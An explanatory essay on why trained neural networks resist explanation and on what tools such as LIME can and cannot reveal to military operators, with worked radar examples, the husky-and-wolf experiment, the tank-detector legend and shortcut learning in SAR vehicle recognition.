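# Why learned AI systems resist explanation, and what explanation tools can and cannot do for military operators

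## Why a trained network cannot be read as a list of steps

An AI system is opaque when people cannot trace its outputs to reasons they can follow. Most current AI systems are opaque to some degree because most are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Engineers call these numbers parameters, and most of them weights. An image recogniser typically has millions of parameters. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or more.

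Armed forces now use networks to recognise vehicles in images, recommend targets and draft plans. Under several sets of rules, the people who use these networks should understand them or be able to explain their outputs. Researchers have built various tools to help them do so.

A network's designers choose its size, arithmetic and training procedure, and could describe all three in a few pages. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, says that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

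### A written rule and a trained one

Suppose an engineer wants software that separates missiles from aircraft on an air-defence display. For each track (a moving object that the radar follows from sweep to sweep), the radar supplies a speed and an altitude. The engineer could write a rule that labels a track "missile" if its speed is above 200 metres per second and its altitude is below 1,000 metres, and "aircraft" otherwise. This crude rule would mislabel a fast jet flying low, but anyone can read it and say in advance what it will do with any track. When it goes wrong, the engineer can find the condition responsible and change it, for example by raising the speed threshold from 200 to 230 metres per second.

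To train a network for the same job, the engineer collects thousands of past tracks, each correctly labeled, and sets up a network with random weights, without writing any thresholds. Training then repeats a cycle that starts when a track enters the network as numbers (two here; for a photograph, the brightness of every pixel). The numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The last layer gives the output.

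A loss function then compares the output with the label and returns a single number, which is larger the further apart they are. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines it essentially as a measure of discrepancy between prediction and label. The last step is gradient descent, in which the training software uses calculus to find, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter grew slightly. The software then adjusts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After thousands or millions of these cycles, the engineer stops training, freezes the weights and puts the network to use.

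### Eight numbers, worked through

A network for the radar task can be very small. Give it two inputs, speed in hundreds of metres per second and altitude in kilometres, then two hidden units, A and B, and one output. An output above zero means "missile". Let the parameters at some point in training be these:

```
A      = ReLU(1 × speed − 2 × altitude + 1)
B      = ReLU(0.5 × speed + 1 × altitude − 1)
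output = 2 × A − 2 × B
```

A track at 300 metres per second and 1 kilometre enters the network as 3 and 1. Unit A comes to 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Unit B comes to 1.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5. The output is 4 − 3 = 1, so the label is "missile".

Suppose the network takes one training step on a missile track with a target output of 2. Its output is 1, so the loss, which is the square of the gap, is also 1. Calculus shows that raising the weight from speed into unit A by a tiny amount would lower the loss by about twelve times that amount, so with a step size of 0.001 the weight goes from 1 to 1.012. The weight from speed into unit B goes from 0.5 to 0.488, and the other six parameters shift by smaller amounts. The output for the same track rises to 1.19 and the loss falls to 0.66. Nobody chose 1.012, and an engineer could not write a comment beside it explaining why it has that value. The change to that weight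 helped lower the loss on this track in combination with the seven other changes, and the next track will change it again.

Another way to change the original eight numbers is to double everything that goes into unit A and halve the weight that comes out of it.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Into unit A (speed, altitude, bias) | 1, −2, 1 | 2, −4, 2 |
| Value of unit A | 2 | 4 |
| Weight out of unit A | 2 | 1 |
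| Contribution of A to the output | 4 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |

The output stays the same for this track and every other. Doubling the sum inside a ReLU doubles the result if the sum is positive and leaves it at zero if not, so the halved weight always cancels the change. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, does not change what the network computes. Zhao and colleagues collect other changes of this kind. The simplest is swapping two hidden units along with their weights. Ten units in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without affecting the output.

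So we can't say whether −4 is a strong weight by looking at it alone. Unlike a line of the engineer's rule, a single weight has no meaning until someone combines it with the weights around it.

With only eight parameters, a person can work out their combined effect. A few lines of algebra show that above 750 metres, this network labels a track a missile whenever its speed, in hundreds of metres per second, exceeds six times its altitude in kilometres, minus four. The cut-off is 200 metres per second at 1 kilometre and 500 at 1.5 kilometres. The same algebra reveals a defect that nobody would guess from a glance at the weights. Below 500 metres, the network labels every track a missile, even a hovering helicopter. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) leaves hand-written systems and some small trained models out of its discussion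 of opacity in military AI for roughly this reason, since people can generally understand how both work.

### Why the patience runs out

**Training scores a network's outputs, not the steps that produce them.** The loss compares a result with a label, so any internal route to the right result gets the same loss, whether or not a specialist would recognise it as a reason. Some routes rely on a shortcut, a cue that separates the classes in the training data but is not the thing the system was meant to recognise. Testing has the same limit because it also compares results with labels. Barez and colleagues note that good results on any finite set of tests do not establish the mechanism behind them.

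**Units and features do not match one to one.** An engineer could label a unit "has wheels" or "has a gun barrel" if it responded only to that property of the input. Some units in image networks come close to this, but many respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

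One explanation for this is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to observe this directly. They generated artificial data with five features of differing importance and trained a network to compress them into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network used one number for each of the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

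Five features can fit into two dimensions with their directions spaced 72 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, a reading in the direction of either neighbour gives 0.31, although the neighbour is absent. A reading in the direction of either of the other two features gives −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero. Subtracting 0.31 before applying ReLU also removes the neighbours' false readings, but it reduces the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the same trade-off in general terms. The filtering removes small, rare interference but shrinks the real values somewhat, which is worthwhile as long as the features seldom occur together.

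The network is hard to inspect because all five features affect the horizontal number. A value of 0.31 might mean that the first feature is weakly present, or that the second or fifth is present at full strength.

Researchers have not settled how much of the mixing of features in large networks comes from superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results from toy models carry over, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Units can also serve several features without any crowding. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation is enough, because the features keep separate directions but those directions no longer line up with the units. For a person trying to read the network, the cause matters less than it might seem, because the units are mixed either way. A single behavior can also be spread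 across many parts of a network. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in a language model, which may involve many layers and components, so finding one direction that controls it does not show that there are no others.

**The complete record is too long for a person to check.** Anyone who has the weights can have a computer print every multiplication that led to an output. But checking one multiplication per second, without sleep, would take about 116 days for a network that uses each of ten million weights once, and almost 32 years for a billion. The algebra that exposed the helicopter problem scales even worse. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so two units leave at most four cases to work through, while fifty can leave more than a quadrillion.

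Length alone is enough to make a system opaque, including one that isn't a neural network. A rule book with a million nested if-then clauses would be opaque even if every clause were in plain English.

**Many different networks fit the same data equally well.** Unlike rescaled versions of one network, these networks can compute different things and still earn the same score. Suppose every missile in the training tracks flew fast and low, and every aircraft slow and high. A network that uses only speed gets every training track right. So does one that uses only altitude, and so do many that combine the two. Given a slow, low helicopter, which the data never included, the speed network would classify it as an aircraft and the altitude network would classify it as a missile. Which network the engineer ends up with can depend on chance factors such as the random starting weights. Zhao and colleagues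 note that training outcomes can be highly sensitive to these weights and to details of the procedure. A perfect score on the available data therefore doesn't show what the network's output depends on, and the data don't fully explain why this network rather than another is on the ship.

Some researchers try to build networks that are easier to read from the start, for example by training them so that each computation uses only a few units. Barez and colleagues report that this reduces accuracy, though using larger models can recover some of it.

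### What "probabilistic" and "0.9" mean

A trained recognition network normally gives the same image the same label every time, although people often call neural networks probabilistic and conclude that they behave randomly. Chance plays a part in training, through the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Once the weights are frozen, the same image goes through the same multiplications. Rounding can differ slightly between chips, which occasionally changes the label in a close case. Language models are a partial exception. The network gives the possible next words the same scores each time, apart from the same rounding differences, but the software around it usually picks a word at random, with higher-scoring words more likely to be picked. An engineer can turn this random selection off.

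When a recogniser gives a baffling answer, running it again on the same picture will give the same answer. A slightly different picture may well give a different one, which probably explains much of why recognisers seem random.

The other misunderstanding is to read the score beside the label as the chance that the label is right. A display that reads "missile, 0.9" does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the object is a missile. The number usually comes from a formula called softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each output, then divides each result by the total. Raw outputs of 2.2 for "missile" and 0 for "aircraft" give 9.03 / 10.03, or 0.90. Doubling every raw output would not change which is largest, so every track would keep its label and the network would make exactly as many mistakes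 as before. But the outputs would now be 4.4 and 0, which give a score of 0.99, and the two scores cannot both be the chance that the label is right.

To find out how reliable a score of 0.9 is, an engineer has to gather many cases that scored about 0.9 and have known answers, then count how many the network got right. If it got about 90% right, and its accuracy also matches its scores at other levels, the network is calibrated. If it got only 70% right, the scores are overconfident, and the engineer can often correct them with a simple rescaling. Even then, the count holds only for cases like those in the sample. Under distribution shift, when the data a system meets in use differs from the data used to develop it, a score of 0.9 may correspond to a different accuracy while looking the same on the screen.

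### Five terms that come apart

Authors use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper on transparency in military AI, uses interpretability to mean that a model's operators understand how it functions and the reasoning behind its decisions, and explainability to mean a sufficient technical account of how it arrives at them. Others treat the two words as synonyms, but it is simpler to keep the two meanings separate.

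A system is opaque to the people who deal with it when they cannot trace its outputs to reasons. An interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches an output, like the engineer's written rule. A post hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate tool, or the model itself, gives afterward. It is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, not if it merely sounds right. A system is predictable if people can say beforehand what it will do, even if they don't know why.

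In the earlier example, every missile in the training tracks flew fast and low. A navy buys a large network trained on those tracks, and its output happens to depend only on altitude, though nobody can see this in the weights. The supplier has added a message to the display, "flagged for high speed", which operators find sensible. For months the ship patrols waters where the traffic resembles the training data, and the crew correctly predict nearly every label. The system is opaque and its explanation is unfaithful, because the network doesn't use speed, yet its outputs are predictable.

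Then the ship moves to a coast where helicopters fly. Going by the message, the crew expect the network to label a slow, low track "aircraft", but it labels the track "missile". The explanation has done harm, because without it the crew might have kept a more open mind about what the network could do.

If the navy replaced the network with a one-line rule, "below 500 metres, label it a missile", the new model would be interpretable but would make exactly the same mistake. The advantage is that somebody could read the rule in port and object to it.

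### Secrecy, and lack of training

The opacity described so far is one of three kinds that Jenna Burrell distinguished in an influential 2016 article. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an article on AI in medicine, quotes her description of it as a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". The other two kinds arise for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. A company or state may keep a system secret on purpose, or the person using it may lack the training to read code and so be unable to understand even a well-documented program.

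Burrell distinguished the three because they call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the same point to the governance of AI. Disclosure ends secrecy, but publishing the weights of a large network gives the public a file of several billion numbers. A course in machine learning helps an officer who lacks the background, but it does not shorten the 116 days of multiplication. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that explanation tools can address both the lack of training and the mismatch of scale, while secrecy can be hard to solve and in some cases nobody wants it solved. That seems right about secrecy, but the claim about the other two concerns what explanations could do, and experiments are needed to find out whether existing tools do it.

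A military operator may well meet all three together. Marijan expects military AI to remain highly classified because states fear giving away a technical edge or showing an adversary how to interfere with a system. Commercial products, which Ukraine's forces have used, may arrive without adequate testing for war. Wood and Rebera add that, even without secrecy, someone fully competent to understand a network in principle may be unable to in practice because it has so many connections. If the developer retrains the network every few weeks, a new version can replace the old one before anybody has finished reviewing it.

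### What armed forces mean by "predictable" and "understandable"

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), did much to settle what these terms mean in military debates. It starts from the demand that an AI system do what people expect of it, and do so for intelligible reasons. The radar example shows that a system can meet the first part of this demand for months while failing the second.

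Holland Michel prefers "understandability" to "explainability". As Marijan reports the argument, the broader word covers both the system's technical properties and the capacity of the person who has to understand it, and it avoids implying that the machine is an agent giving an account of itself. The engineer who tested a system may understand it when a tired lieutenant with forty seconds does not, and inspecting the system alone will not reveal that difference.

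The study uses "predictable" in two senses. A system is technically predictable if it performs in use as its testing or training data would lead one to expect. It is operationally predictable if the people using it can anticipate its actions in the situation they are in. Marijan's example of technical predictability failing is a reconnaissance system that works well in Ukraine, after rigorous testing there, and is then deployed in a desert. Operational predictability is harder to achieve because it depends on the terrain, the crew and an enemy with every incentive to act in ways the test data did not cover. Holland Michel accepts that nobody can foresee every scenario, but still concludes that responsible use requires a high degree of both predictability and understandability.

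Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who was at times "satisfied with traceability, not explainability", meaning that he wanted to follow and monitor the critical parts of the process without knowing what every "neuron" was doing. That may be a reasonable standard for running an operation, but Marijan cautions that if a strike may have been a war crime, investigators will need enough of an explanation to tell a malfunction from a human decision.

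### Three military uses

How much a network's opacity matters depends on what the output is and what the operator can check it against. In recognition, a network receives data from a camera, a radar or another sensor and returns a label with a score. Wood and Rebera imagine a system that flags an unarmed person as a threat, for reasons its users could not have foreseen. An operator reviews the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. Opacity does little harm in this case because the operator can judge the same evidence independently. That protection is lost when few people can read the image or there is no time to look at it, and it is absent in a weapon that selects and engages targets without a human decision.

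Target recommendation usually relies on a decision-support system, which is software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. Israel's use of such systems in Gaza has drawn the most attention. Marijan notes that Israel has disclosed little about how they work and denies using AI to select targets without human involvement. A recommendation is harder to check than a label on a picture. It may draw on many records of different ages and quality, and an officer who sees only a name or a building near the top of a list has nothing equivalent to the video clip.

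Planning with language models is the newest of the three. Wood and Rebera count these models among the systems that are opaque both in practice and in principle. Their basic training follows the cycle described above, with a loss that compares the model's scores for the next fragment of text with the fragment that actually came next. For a staff officer, they differ from the other systems because they give reasons in fluent prose. A model can recommend a crossing point and add three paragraphs on bridges, weather and enemy reserves. Those paragraphs are an explanation in the sense above, and they come from the same weights as the recommendation. The quality of the prose does not establish whether the explanation is faithful, which researchers investigate partly by looking inside the models.

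## The husky and wolf experiment, and the story of the tank detector

An image recogniser, unlike a language model, gives no reasons with its output, so a separate explanation tool is needed to find out what a label depended on. The best-known demonstration of such a tool used photographs of huskies and wolves. Writers on AI often tell it alongside a much older story about an army network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. The husky experiment did take place, though not quite as people usually tell it, but the tank failure probably never happened.

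The husky and wolf experiment and the tank detector story are both about shortcuts, like the reliance on low altitude in the missile example. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, including real use. One of its examples is a classifier that found pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It identified which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction.

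### Why test accuracy misses a shortcut

Engineers usually gather one collection of labelled examples, split it at random, train on one part and test on the other. This catches a network that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same cue in both parts.

Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a very simple example. In their training images, stars appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on these images easily sorted new ones with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, so it had been using position. A rule based on shape, the one people would use, would have passed the original test equally well. So would a rule that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller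 than the stars.

Testing on more data of the same kind doesn't show whether a model has learned the wrong rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of the wolves in a photo collection stand on snow and 95% of the huskies don't. A rule that checks only for snow will score about 95% on held-out photographs from that collection. Testing it on another ten thousand would measure that score more precisely but wouldn't show that the rule depends on snow. The same rule would label nearly every husky in a snow-covered kennel a wolf.

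Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data. The tester still has to guess which difference matters. Varying the size of the stars and moons would expose a rule that counts pixels, but a rule based on position would pass the test. An explanation tool might help by suggesting what the output depends on, and so what to vary.

### Twenty photographs

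In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested whether LIME, a tool they had developed, could help people catch a classifier using a shortcut. They deliberately built a faulty classifier by hand-picking 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They used an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, to turn the photographs into numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability, to those numbers. On 60 further photographs, the classifier's output was "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

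The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels. Eight labels were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions. Three evaluators read the answers independently, and a majority decided whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

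| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

### How LIME finds the snow

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that the tool only submits inputs and records outputs, without examining the weights, so it works on a network of any size.

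To explain one photograph, LIME first divides it into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the classifier on every copy. Copies that resemble the original count for more than copies that are mostly grey, because the aim is to describe the classifier's behaviour near this photograph ("local") and not in general. Finally, LIME gives weights to a small number of patches so that, for each copy, the weights of the patches still visible add up to roughly the classifier's score. As a formula:

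```
minimise, over g:   Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²  +  Ω(g)

where   π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)
```

x is the original photograph, z is one of the altered copies, and f(z) is the classifier's score for that copy. The list z′ has a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one, and g(z′) is the sum of the weights on the visible patches. D measures how far the copy is from the original, and σ sets how quickly the proximity weight π shrinks with distance. The last term, Ω, limits the explanation to a chosen number of patches, K. It is zero if g uses K patches or fewer and infinite otherwise.

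A fit with two patches and three copies is small enough to do by hand. The photograph shows a husky on snow, and all the numbers are invented.

| Copy | Score for "wolf" | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|
| Snow and dog both visible | 0.9 | 1 |
| Snow visible, dog grey | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Dog visible, snow grey | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If *a* is the weight on the snow and *b* the weight on the dog, LIME has to minimise

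```
(0.9 − a − b)²  +  0.5 × (0.8 − a)²  +  0.5 × (0.2 − b)²
```

The error is smallest at *a* = 0.76 and *b* = 0.16. These add up to 0.92, close to the true score of 0.9, and each is within 0.04 of the score for its patch alone. If K is 1, the explanation may contain only one patch. The best fit with snow alone has an error of about 0.02, compared with 0.48 for the dog alone, so LIME would keep the snow and show the user a photograph with everything else greyed out.

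A real photograph has many more patches, and trying every combination would take too long, so LIME chooses the patches by an approximate method. Explaining one output of the full Inception network took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes.

### What the students' answers support

Before the students saw any explanation, 17 of the 27 already distrusted the classifier, and 12 had named the snow while also speculating about other patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues report that students were much more certain about the snow afterwards. LIME therefore mostly confirmed one of several suspicions for nearly half the group, and drew the attention of most of the others to something they had missed.

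The task was very favourable to the tool. Everyone can recognise snow in a photograph and knows that it isn't part of a wolf, and both of the mistakes shown pointed to the snow. The researchers chose students who knew about misleading correlations because, they explain, the task required that knowledge. An operator without that training, looking at an image whose background means nothing to them, would lack these advantages. In later tests, explanation tools often failed to reveal shortcuts that their users did not already suspect.

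The experiment also lacked two comparisons. No group of students looked at the ten photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the 13 extra mentions of snow might have come from a second look alone. There was also no good classifier for comparison. Losing trust was the right response here because the classifier was bad, but the experiment could not show whether LIME's greyed-out pictures would also reduce trust in a good one. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that the sample was small.

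LIME also has limits that better photographs or more students would not remove. It can explain a label only by highlighting patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches accounts for that label, because the tone covers the whole image. LIME also gives each patch a separate weight, and a sum of these weights cannot properly describe an either-or rule. If snow in either of two patches is enough for "wolf", greying out one of them changes nothing as long as the other is visible. The researchers point out that LIME can estimate and report how well its simple fit matches the classifier on the altered copies. A user who saw a poor fit would at least know not to rely on the explanation.

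People often retell the experiment as an accident, although the paper states, "We trained this bad classifier intentionally". PNNL (2021), a US national laboratory, introduces explainable AI with a version in which most of the huskies were indoors, most of the wolves were outdoors, and the scientists discovered the problem when the program failed on new photographs. Some of the confusion may have come from a University of California, Irvine, report on a talk by Singh, who co-wrote the paper. The report describes a classifier that a student built in a few hours and that "seemed to work" at first, but doesn't mention that the fault was deliberate.

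In the husky and wolf experiment, the researchers already knew the fault and measured how many students identified it. The retelling, in which someone discovers the fault by accident, makes the experiment look like evidence that an explanation tool can uncover unknown faults, which is what a navy would want from one.

### The newsgroup classifiers

The same paper contains a better test that gets less attention. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, using 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts from old internet discussion groups. The classifier got 94% of the held-out posts right. When they ran LIME on one of its outputs, the words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.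 Nobody had planted this pattern, and according to the paper, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with the same kind of problem.

*LIME* (2016), a blog post by Ribeiro, shows why the test score did not reveal the problem. "Posting" was also in almost 20% of the test examples, and only two of those were about Christianity. The post also tests an explanation of a different classifier, made of 500 decision trees. That classifier gave one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME attributed 0.14 and 0.12 of that to the header words "Host" and "NNTP". If those weights were right, deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.31, and it did.

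To measure the damage, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same data after removing by hand many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. They then collected 819 web pages for each class and tested both classifiers on them.

| | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out newsgroup posts | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| New web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

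The original classifier did not do much better on the web pages than guessing, which would score 50%, but anyone who relied on the usual test score would have chosen it.

The researchers then asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which classifier would do better in the real world. The recruits knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations for six posts, with at most six words in each explanation. Each version of the experiment had 100 recruits, and they were good at picking the better classifier. They did best when LIME produced the explanations and software picked the posts to cover as many of the important words as possible. In a further experiment, similar recruits marked words that the original classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those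 words. Three rounds took about eleven minutes in total, and accuracy rose on the web pages, which the recruits did not know existed.

This is stronger evidence that explanations help than the husky experiment is. The fault was real, the users were not specialists, and they had to choose between two classifiers, so general suspicion would not have helped them. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who looked through many mistakes on the same data without explanations did not notice the serious problems.

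It worked because the cue was a word. A person who has never heard of a support vector machine (the type of classifier involved) can still see that "Posting" has nothing to do with God. The participants also had time, and were judging a classifier before anyone used it. An operator with one output on a screen has a harder job, which neither experiment tested.

### The tank detector

Geirhos and colleagues list the "tank legend" among the older names for shortcut learning. In a common version, the US Army wants a network that can find camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of them, and find that it sorts the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then runs its own tests and finds that the network does no better than chance. Eventually someone notices that the network had learned to recognize the weather, because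 the photographers took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

The tank story illustrates the problem well. The photos the researchers held back for testing had the same weather pattern as the photos they trained on, so the test could not expose the shortcut. LIME would also have had difficulty showing the cue, because overall brightness, like sepia tone, is a property of the whole picture.

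*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects more than twenty tellings, which differ in nearly every detail. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two prominent critics of AI, published a version in 1992 in which the photos with tanks were taken on the sunny day. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, speaking in 2011, blamed two rolls of film that had developed differently. In other versions, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cut-outs, and the cue is the angle of the shadows or the quality of spy photographs. In a 2002 university lecture, the story takes place in the 1991 Gulf War, and unmanned tanks fire wildly on hazy days. One person remembers hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

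In some versions of the story, the network fails on photographs held back from the original set. A network that does this has probably memorised its training examples, which is a different fault from learning a shortcut and one that ordinary testing catches.

*Detecting Tanks* (2015), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, describes an attempt to find the source of the tank story. The 1992 article by the two Dreyfuses introduces it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is an older name for work on neural networks). A book Hubert Dreyfus published that year repeats the passage almost word for word but omits "the legend of". Neither cites a source. Kaufman thought the story was probably made up, because even the early tellers had doubts about it, it lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts, and nobody who had worked on such a project had come forward to say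 what really happened.

In a 2013 email to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin claimed to be the source of the story. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the text. Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which a speaker described a network that could be trained to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin remarked that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He did not mention anyone checking this, so the email does not confirm that the network failed. He was also relying on a memory some fifty years old, and his account involves two pictures, while the popular story has two hundred.

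There was a project that Fredkin could have been talking about. Kanal and Randall (1964), in *Recognition system design by statistical analysis*, presented work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the sponsoring Army agency to classify the final reports, which prevented the team from publishing the results. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that Fredkin heard this talk, that people later repeated his objection as fact, and that secrecy kept the researchers from answering it. The essay also notes that the group's earlier studies had used a processing step that removes overall brightness and keeps edges, so the system may not have been capable of the mistake. This account is coherent, but no document shows that Fredkin attended the talk.

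The declassified *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) gives a better idea of what such work looked like. It describes a recogniser that adjusted its weights whenever it got a training image wrong. In one test the machine correctly identified 88.9% of the tank images and 61.4% of the backgrounds, or 84.3% overall. Those percentages imply that about five in six of the images showed tanks, so a machine that always answered "tank" would have scored around 83%. The report mentions no trouble with the weather, and nothing connects it to the legend. But it does complain that companies seemed to pick test images to suit their own devices, "since good results promote any program", and it asks for a shared film library covering different surroundings, seasons and film quality.

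There is no good evidence that the tank failure happened. The story has been retold for decades, but it traces back to a remark from the audience, and there is a plausible account of how it could have started without a real failure. The failure can't be ruled out, because the Army classified some of this work and may hold an unreleased record of it.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* goes further and argues that people should stop telling the story because it makes the problem seem more common than it is. Engineers now routinely standardise the brightness of images and train on artificially lightened and darkened copies. They also often start from a network that has already learned from a million or more varied photographs. A modern network is therefore unlikely to fail in exactly this way. However, Geirhos and colleagues find that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts.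 The essay seems right about brightness, but removing one cue leaves the others. Researchers have since documented military radar recognisers that relied on the ground around the vehicles.

The essay also records a case that could replace the legend. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, was building a classifier for 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed them in alcohol, one box at a time. The bubbles that formed in the alcohol looked different from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate until a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. The map exposed a fault that nobody had planted, and Dietterich knew what an insect looks like and could have the pictures taken again. He advised randomising the order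 of the photographs even without knowing what might go wrong, which would have broken the link between the bubbles and the class of insect.

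## Radar systems that recognise vehicles by the ground around them

Radar researchers have documented real failures of the kind described in the tank legend. In a standard set of radar images, a network can learn to identify most of the military vehicles from the ground around them, with the vehicles blanked out. This works because the ground looks slightly different around each type of vehicle, and the same differences appear in both the training and test images.

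### Radar images and their standard test

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite, day or night and through cloud. The radar sends out pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them, which makes the picture much sharper than the real antenna could produce alone. Each pixel's brightness shows how strongly that spot reflected the pulses. A tank's metal corners appear as bright points, and the ground the tank hides from the radar appears as a dark shadow. The speckled grey echo from the surrounding grass, soil and trees is called clutter.

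Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, note that an untrained person cannot tell different vehicles apart in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. Armed forces therefore need specialists for the work, or automatic target recognition (ATR) software to do some of it. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, explain that the software first picks out small patches of the image that may contain a vehicle and then labels each patch. Because vehicles have irregular outlines and differ in size, the patch nearly always includes some of the surrounding ground.

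The usual test of the labelling step is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of images from the 1990s that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released to the public. It shows ten types of military vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. More than half of the studies in the field still rely on it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Researchers train networks on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal, then test them on images taken at 15 degrees. The networks now label about 99% of the test images correctly.

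The two sets of images have a lot in common besides the vehicles. Liu and colleagues point out that most of the public images come from one location. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces the first warnings to 2004 and 2005, more than a decade before LIME existed. Schumacher and colleagues showed then that several recognition methods scored well by using clutter that the training and test images shared, and they cautioned against expecting the same results in real conditions.

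### With the vehicle blanked out

Shaya measured how well a modern network can recognise vehicles in radar images when the vehicles themselves are hidden. The network, ConvNeXt, had already been trained on ordinary photographs. Shaya trained separate copies of it on whole radar images, on images with a black square over the vehicle, and on images with everything outside such a square blacked out. The square was the same size in every image of a set, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. Each figure below is the average of three training runs.

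| | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |

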